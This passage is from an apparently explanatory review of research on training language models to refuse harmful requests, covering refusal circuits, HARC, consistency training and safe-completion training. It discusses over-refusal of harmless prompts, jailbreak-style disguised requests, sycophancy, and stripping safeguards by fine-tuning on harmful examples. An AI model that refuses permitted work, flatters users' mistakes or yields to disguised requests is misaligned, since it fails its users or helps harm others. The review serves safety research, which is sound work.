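The two SFT runs can be compared fairly because they used the same 20,000 prompts, 16,000 ordinary and 4,000 about safety. ORPO needs a worse answer for every prompt, so the researchers matched the 4,000 safety prompts against the collection they came from and obtained 11,179 training examples. ORPO therefore apparently saw nearly three times as many safety examples as the SFT runs and no ordinary ones, although the paper calls the data matched. This difference could explain much of ORPO's lower harmful compliance, but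 it is a less natural explanation for the drop in Llama's over-refusal, since extra safety data usually makes a model refuse more. Running plain SFT on the preferred answers from ORPO's data would show how much the comparison with worse answers contributes.

The scoring adds some uncertainty because the researchers counted refusals of harmless prompts by searching for stock phrases, which could favour one training method over another.

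### Refusal circuits and a three-way trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the refusal circuit in each model, meaning the components that produce its refusals. Each layer contains attention heads and a block called an MLP, which processes each token separately. The researchers ran a model on a harmful prompt, replaced one component's activations with those from a harmless prompt, and calculated

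effect = (d_patched − d_harmful) / (d_harmless − d_harmful)

where d is the model's score for its most likely refusal token minus its score for its most likely compliance token. Suppose d is 4 on the harmful prompt and −4 on the harmless one. If replacing one component lowers it from 4 to 0, the effect is 0.5, so that component accounts for half of the difference. A negative effect means that the component was holding refusal back.

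In Llama after plain SFT, the most influential component was an attention head in layer 30 that suppressed refusal, with an effect of −0.33. Its effect was weaker after SFT with reasoning (−0.20) and ORPO (−0.15). After SFT with reasoning, the MLP in layer 31 had the largest effect (0.90), while after ORPO the effects were spread more evenly across several MLPs. The researchers suggest that attention heads are sensitive to wording, which would explain why plain SFT failed so often on reworded requests.

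The other models make this explanation less convincing. In Gemma, plain SFT and ORPO both spread refusal evenly over many components, but harmful compliance on StrongREJECT was 31.0% after SFT and 0% after ORPO. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three methods. Evidently, the layout of a circuit doesn't by itself determine how robust the refusals are.

In all three models, the refusal directions from plain SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from SFT with reasoning. The choice of prompts can't explain this, because the two SFT runs used the same prompts and ORPO used different ones. Reasoning seems to give models another way to arrive at a refusal, though part of the difference may be timing, since a model that reasons first is not yet about to refuse when it finishes reading the prompt.

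Nguyen and colleagues want refusals that do not depend on a few fragile components, that developers can strengthen without damaging other abilities, and that developers can correct with small edits. None of the methods achieved all three, which they call an alignment trilemma.

The evidence comes from steering the models toward or away from refusal. Steering Llama toward refusal badly damaged its general knowledge. In the version trained with plain SFT, for example, accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 35.5% to zero. Steering worked much better on Gemma. In the version trained with SFT and reasoning, it cut harmful compliance on WildJailbreak from 36.0% to 17.2% without lowering test accuracy, but that version's refusals relied on an uneven circuit, and reasoning takes extra computation. Gemma's ORPO model had a more even circuit but refused too often. Steering it away from refusal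 reduced over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while harmful compliance rose by less than one percentage point. Adjusting a single attention head did not work reliably in any model the researchers tried.

This pattern comes from nine small trained models and doesn't show that the three properties conflict in principle. The researchers also apply the second property inconsistently. They define it as keeping other abilities intact during steering. Gemma's ORPO model did this, but they count its over-refusal as a failure.

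### Training recognition and refusal together

If a model can recognise harm without refusing, a developer can directly train the link between recognising harm and refusing. *HARC* does this with the harmfulness and refusal directions. The researchers first tracked both signals while models answered disguised requests. Some disguises suppressed the harm signal while the model read the request, but the signal reappeared once the model began writing the harmful answer. The refusal signal often returned too, but only after the answer had begun.

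HARC therefore trains the model at both points. Let a be the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the harmfulness direction at the end of the request, and let b be the similarity with the refusal direction at the end of the whole prompt. The loss is

max(0, 0.5 − a) + max(0, 0.5 − b) for a harmful request
max(0, a) + max(0, b) for a harmless one

A model that recognises a harmful request but is not about to refuse it might have a = 0.5 and b = 0.1. Its loss is 0.4, all from the weak refusal signal. HARC applies the same loss to the average activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer, using directions calculated from answers. It also trains the model to write refusals and heavily penalises changes to its predictions on harmless prompts. It recalculates the directions every 200 steps because training gradually shifts them.

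This loss raises each signal separately on the same harmful requests. No part of it depends on both signals, so any link between them has to emerge from training them together. The two directions became more alike in the trained layers, and the activations for two of three kinds of disguised request moved close to those for plain harmful requests.

The researchers compared HARC with five other methods. SFT used the same data. Circuit Breakers and RepBend also change how a model represents harmful requests, and CAST steers an unmodified model toward refusal when certain conditions are met. The harm score below is a judge's average rating of answers to disguised requests, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. (The paper calls it an attack success rate, but it is not a share of requests.) These are the results for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B:

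| Method | Harm score | XSTest, harmless prompts refused | Average score on general abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.668 |
| SFT | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.647 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.645 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.666 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.551 |
| CAST | 0.355 | 28.3% | 0.559 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.670 |
| HARC, then preference optimisation | 0.015 | 10.0% | 0.660 |

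HARC was the only method that both made Llama safer and reduced over-refusal on XSTest. It did the same for Qwen2.5-7B, lowering the harm score from 0.632 to 0.133 and over-refusal from 9.1% to 2.6%. Adding preference optimisation afterwards helped Llama but raised Qwen's harm score to 0.260. On models about ten times larger, HARC reduced harm scores sharply, but over-refusal rose. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, refused 14.8% of the harmless prompts in a second benchmark, up from 2.7%.

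The researchers also added the parts of the method one at a time. Adding only the penalty for changed predictions to SFT cut Llama's over-refusal from 23.9% to 6.5%. Adding the internal targets as well lowered it to 3.5% and roughly halved the harm score on three kinds of disguise, from 0.233 to 0.120. Most of the improvement on harmless prompts therefore came from the penalty, which preserves the model's ordinary behaviour, while the internal targets mainly improved its resistance to disguises.

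HARC largely failed on one kind of disguised request, lowering the harm score only from 0.350 to 0.290. Neither signal was active when Llama finished processing these requests. HARC strengthens a model's existing recognition of harm and can do little when that recognition is absent.

The harmfulness direction may also reflect phrasing as well as harm. The researchers calculated it from 300 AdvBench prompts and 300 prompts from ordinary conversations, the kind of comparison that made Wang and colleagues' probes misleading. However, refusals on XSTest fell at this model size, whereas a direction that detected only alarming words should have increased them.

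HARC's protection is easy to remove. After the researchers trained the protected Llama model on about 160 harmful examples, it was as unsafe as the original, much like a model with plain SFT. They attribute this to the method changing only a small part of the activations, which is also why it does little damage to other abilities.

### Giving equivalent prompts the same response

Consistency training optimizes a model to treat two versions of a request the same way. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used harmful requests that a model refused when they were plain but answered when they were disguised, which gave them between 830 and 1,330 pairs per model. They tried two kinds of consistency.

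Output consistency uses ordinary SFT to teach the model to give the disguised request the same answer it gave the plain one. Activation consistency instead reduces the squared distance between the model's activations on the two prompts, averaged over all layers and over the final tokens that the prompts share. Both methods use the model's own behaviour on the plain request as the target, so developers don't need to write new refusals whenever their policy changes.

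The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, each averaged over two benchmarks. The SFT baseline used refusals from an older Gemini model.

| Training | Harmful compliance, disguised requests | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| SFT on an older model's answers | 12.6% | 85.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 5.8% | 73.8% |
| Output consistency | 5.7% | 75.5% |
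| Activation consistency | 38.1% | 88.3% |

Output consistency was far more effective against disguised requests, but it made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless look-alikes. Its J was 0.70, slightly below the 0.73 for SFT on old refusals. On Gemma 3 27B, output consistency did better, with 0.77 against 0.65 for SFT. Fresh answers therefore gave no reliable advantage on this task. The training data contained no harmless look-alikes, and the researchers expect that adding some would reduce over-refusal.

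The two kinds of consistency also changed models differently. In an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, training Gemma 3 4B for output consistency made its responses to the two versions of a prompt more similar but its activations less similar. A model can therefore learn to give the same answer to both prompts without processing them more similarly, so matching answers are weak evidence that it judges the prompts the same way internally.

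Consistency training is also limited by the behaviour it copies. If a model answered the plain harmful request, it would learn to answer the disguised one too, so the researchers kept only pairs where the model refused the plain request.

Two follow-ups from May 2026 tried to make the lesson generalise better. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that SFT on fixed answers leads models to memorise surface forms. In their version, the model responds to the disguised request, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, scores each token of the response. Training lowers

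δₜ = log p(yₜ | disguised request, earlier tokens) − log p_frozen(yₜ | plain request, earlier tokens)

averaged over responses the model writes itself. If the model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives it 0.01, δ is about 4.1, and training pushes that token down. Because the responses come from the model as it changes, the method corrects the mistakes it is currently making.

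Han and colleagues tested this on harmful requests absent from training, using a second model that learned to find disguises for each target. The trained models resisted about 99% of the time. The abstract reports 87% resistance for the SFT version, but the introduction gives 87% as the disguises' success rate. In one case, the SFT version also lowered the score on a mathematics test by 28 points, a drop that the new method largely avoided.

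The other follow-up, *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026), found that activation consistency held up better than output consistency in five reasoning models when the disguises adapted to the trained model. The models could still switch to refusing after the researchers replaced their reasoning with that of an unprotected model that had decided to comply. This reverses Irpan and colleagues' ranking, perhaps because Irpan's team used fixed disguises and ran Gemini with its reasoning turned off.

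### Judging the answer instead of the request

All these methods treat refusal as the right response to a harmful request, so the model must decide which requests are harmful. That is difficult when the same information has good and bad uses. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks but refused a slightly more alarming request for the same information. Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, trains the model to be as helpful as it can without giving an unsafe answer.

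The method keeps the two stages of deliberative alignment. In the supervised stage, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each from 0 to 1. Suppose a user asks how car thieves work. Detailed instructions might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. An overview of well-known methods with advice on protecting a car might earn 0.7. Unlike Kim and colleagues' reward, this one uses the same formula for harmful and harmless prompts, though the policy still calls for a refusal when a user states a clear intention to cause harm.

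Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous requests safer. Safety stayed about the same on clearly harmless or malicious requests, apart from a small drop on malicious requests about illegal activity. Safe answers to malicious requests became more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale, mostly because the model offered warnings and alternatives instead of a bare refusal.

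People who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. They rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Its mistakes were also milder, with a third fewer responses in the lowest safety category.

GPT-5 scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on safety for ambiguous requests and 10 points higher for malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the method.

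Disguising a harmful request is less effective under this objective, because the model can withhold dangerous detail without guessing the user's purpose. Judging what an answer would enable is also closer to understanding harm than classifying requests is. But answers have surface cues too, so a model could learn to leave out numbers and steps without learning what makes information dangerous.

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this problem in *OpenSafeIntent*. They wrote 115 sets of requests, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, and tested 20 models on them. High-level answers to ambiguous requests were often unsafe even without a procedure, because they could still reveal mechanisms or weak points. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and then helped with that task in detail were unsafe much less often. Models were also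 safer when asked for plans and procedures than when asked for explanations or help with troubleshooting. This is consistent with models being most cautious when a request appears to ask for instructions.

The researchers counted how often a model responded safely to all three versions of a task. A model that is safe on 80% of each version could be safe on all three for 80% of tasks if its failures fall on the same tasks, or for only 40% if they never overlap. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe on all three versions more often. Responses to ambiguous requests still often switched between safe and unsafe when only the wording changed. The study compares finished models, so it can't show how much safe-completion training helped any of them.

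*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model toward adding explanations and constructive alternatives to its refusals, without changing when it refuses.

### Coverage of the five tests

The studies of these methods cover the five tests of understanding unevenly:

| Method | Change of form | Change of meaning | Internal cause | Unrelated later training | New kinds of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT, SFT with reasoning and ORPO | Disguised requests | Harmless look-alikes | Patching and steering | Not tested | Not tested |
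| HARC | Four kinds of disguise | Harmless look-alikes | Changes in the two directions | Harmful training only | Not tested |
| Consistency training | Familiar and new disguises | Harmless look-alikes | Steering, after activation consistency | Not tested | Safety facts from new subjects |
| Safe-completion training | Paraphrases, in finished models | Matched tasks, in finished models | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

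Several of these tests are weak. The studies in the first three rows used XSTest's harmless questions without the harmful counterparts that differ from them by only a few words. A model can do well on the harmless questions by becoming less sensitive to alarming language, so a good score doesn't show that it judges questions by their meaning. For HARC, nobody directly tested the link between harmfulness and refusal by pushing the trained model along its harmfulness direction and checking whether refusals followed more reliably than before training.

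Han and colleagues ran the only experiment on new kinds of case. They trained models to mention relevant safety facts without being reminded. During training, a frozen copy of the model that could see each fact scored the responses of the model being trained, which could not. They tested the models on facts from entirely different subjects, and their method beat the SFT version in two of three models and matched it in the third. This suggests that a model can learn a general habit of using safety knowledge it already has. However, the experiment measured whether models volunteered a warning, and a model that does so may still fail to refuse an unfamiliar kind of harmful request.
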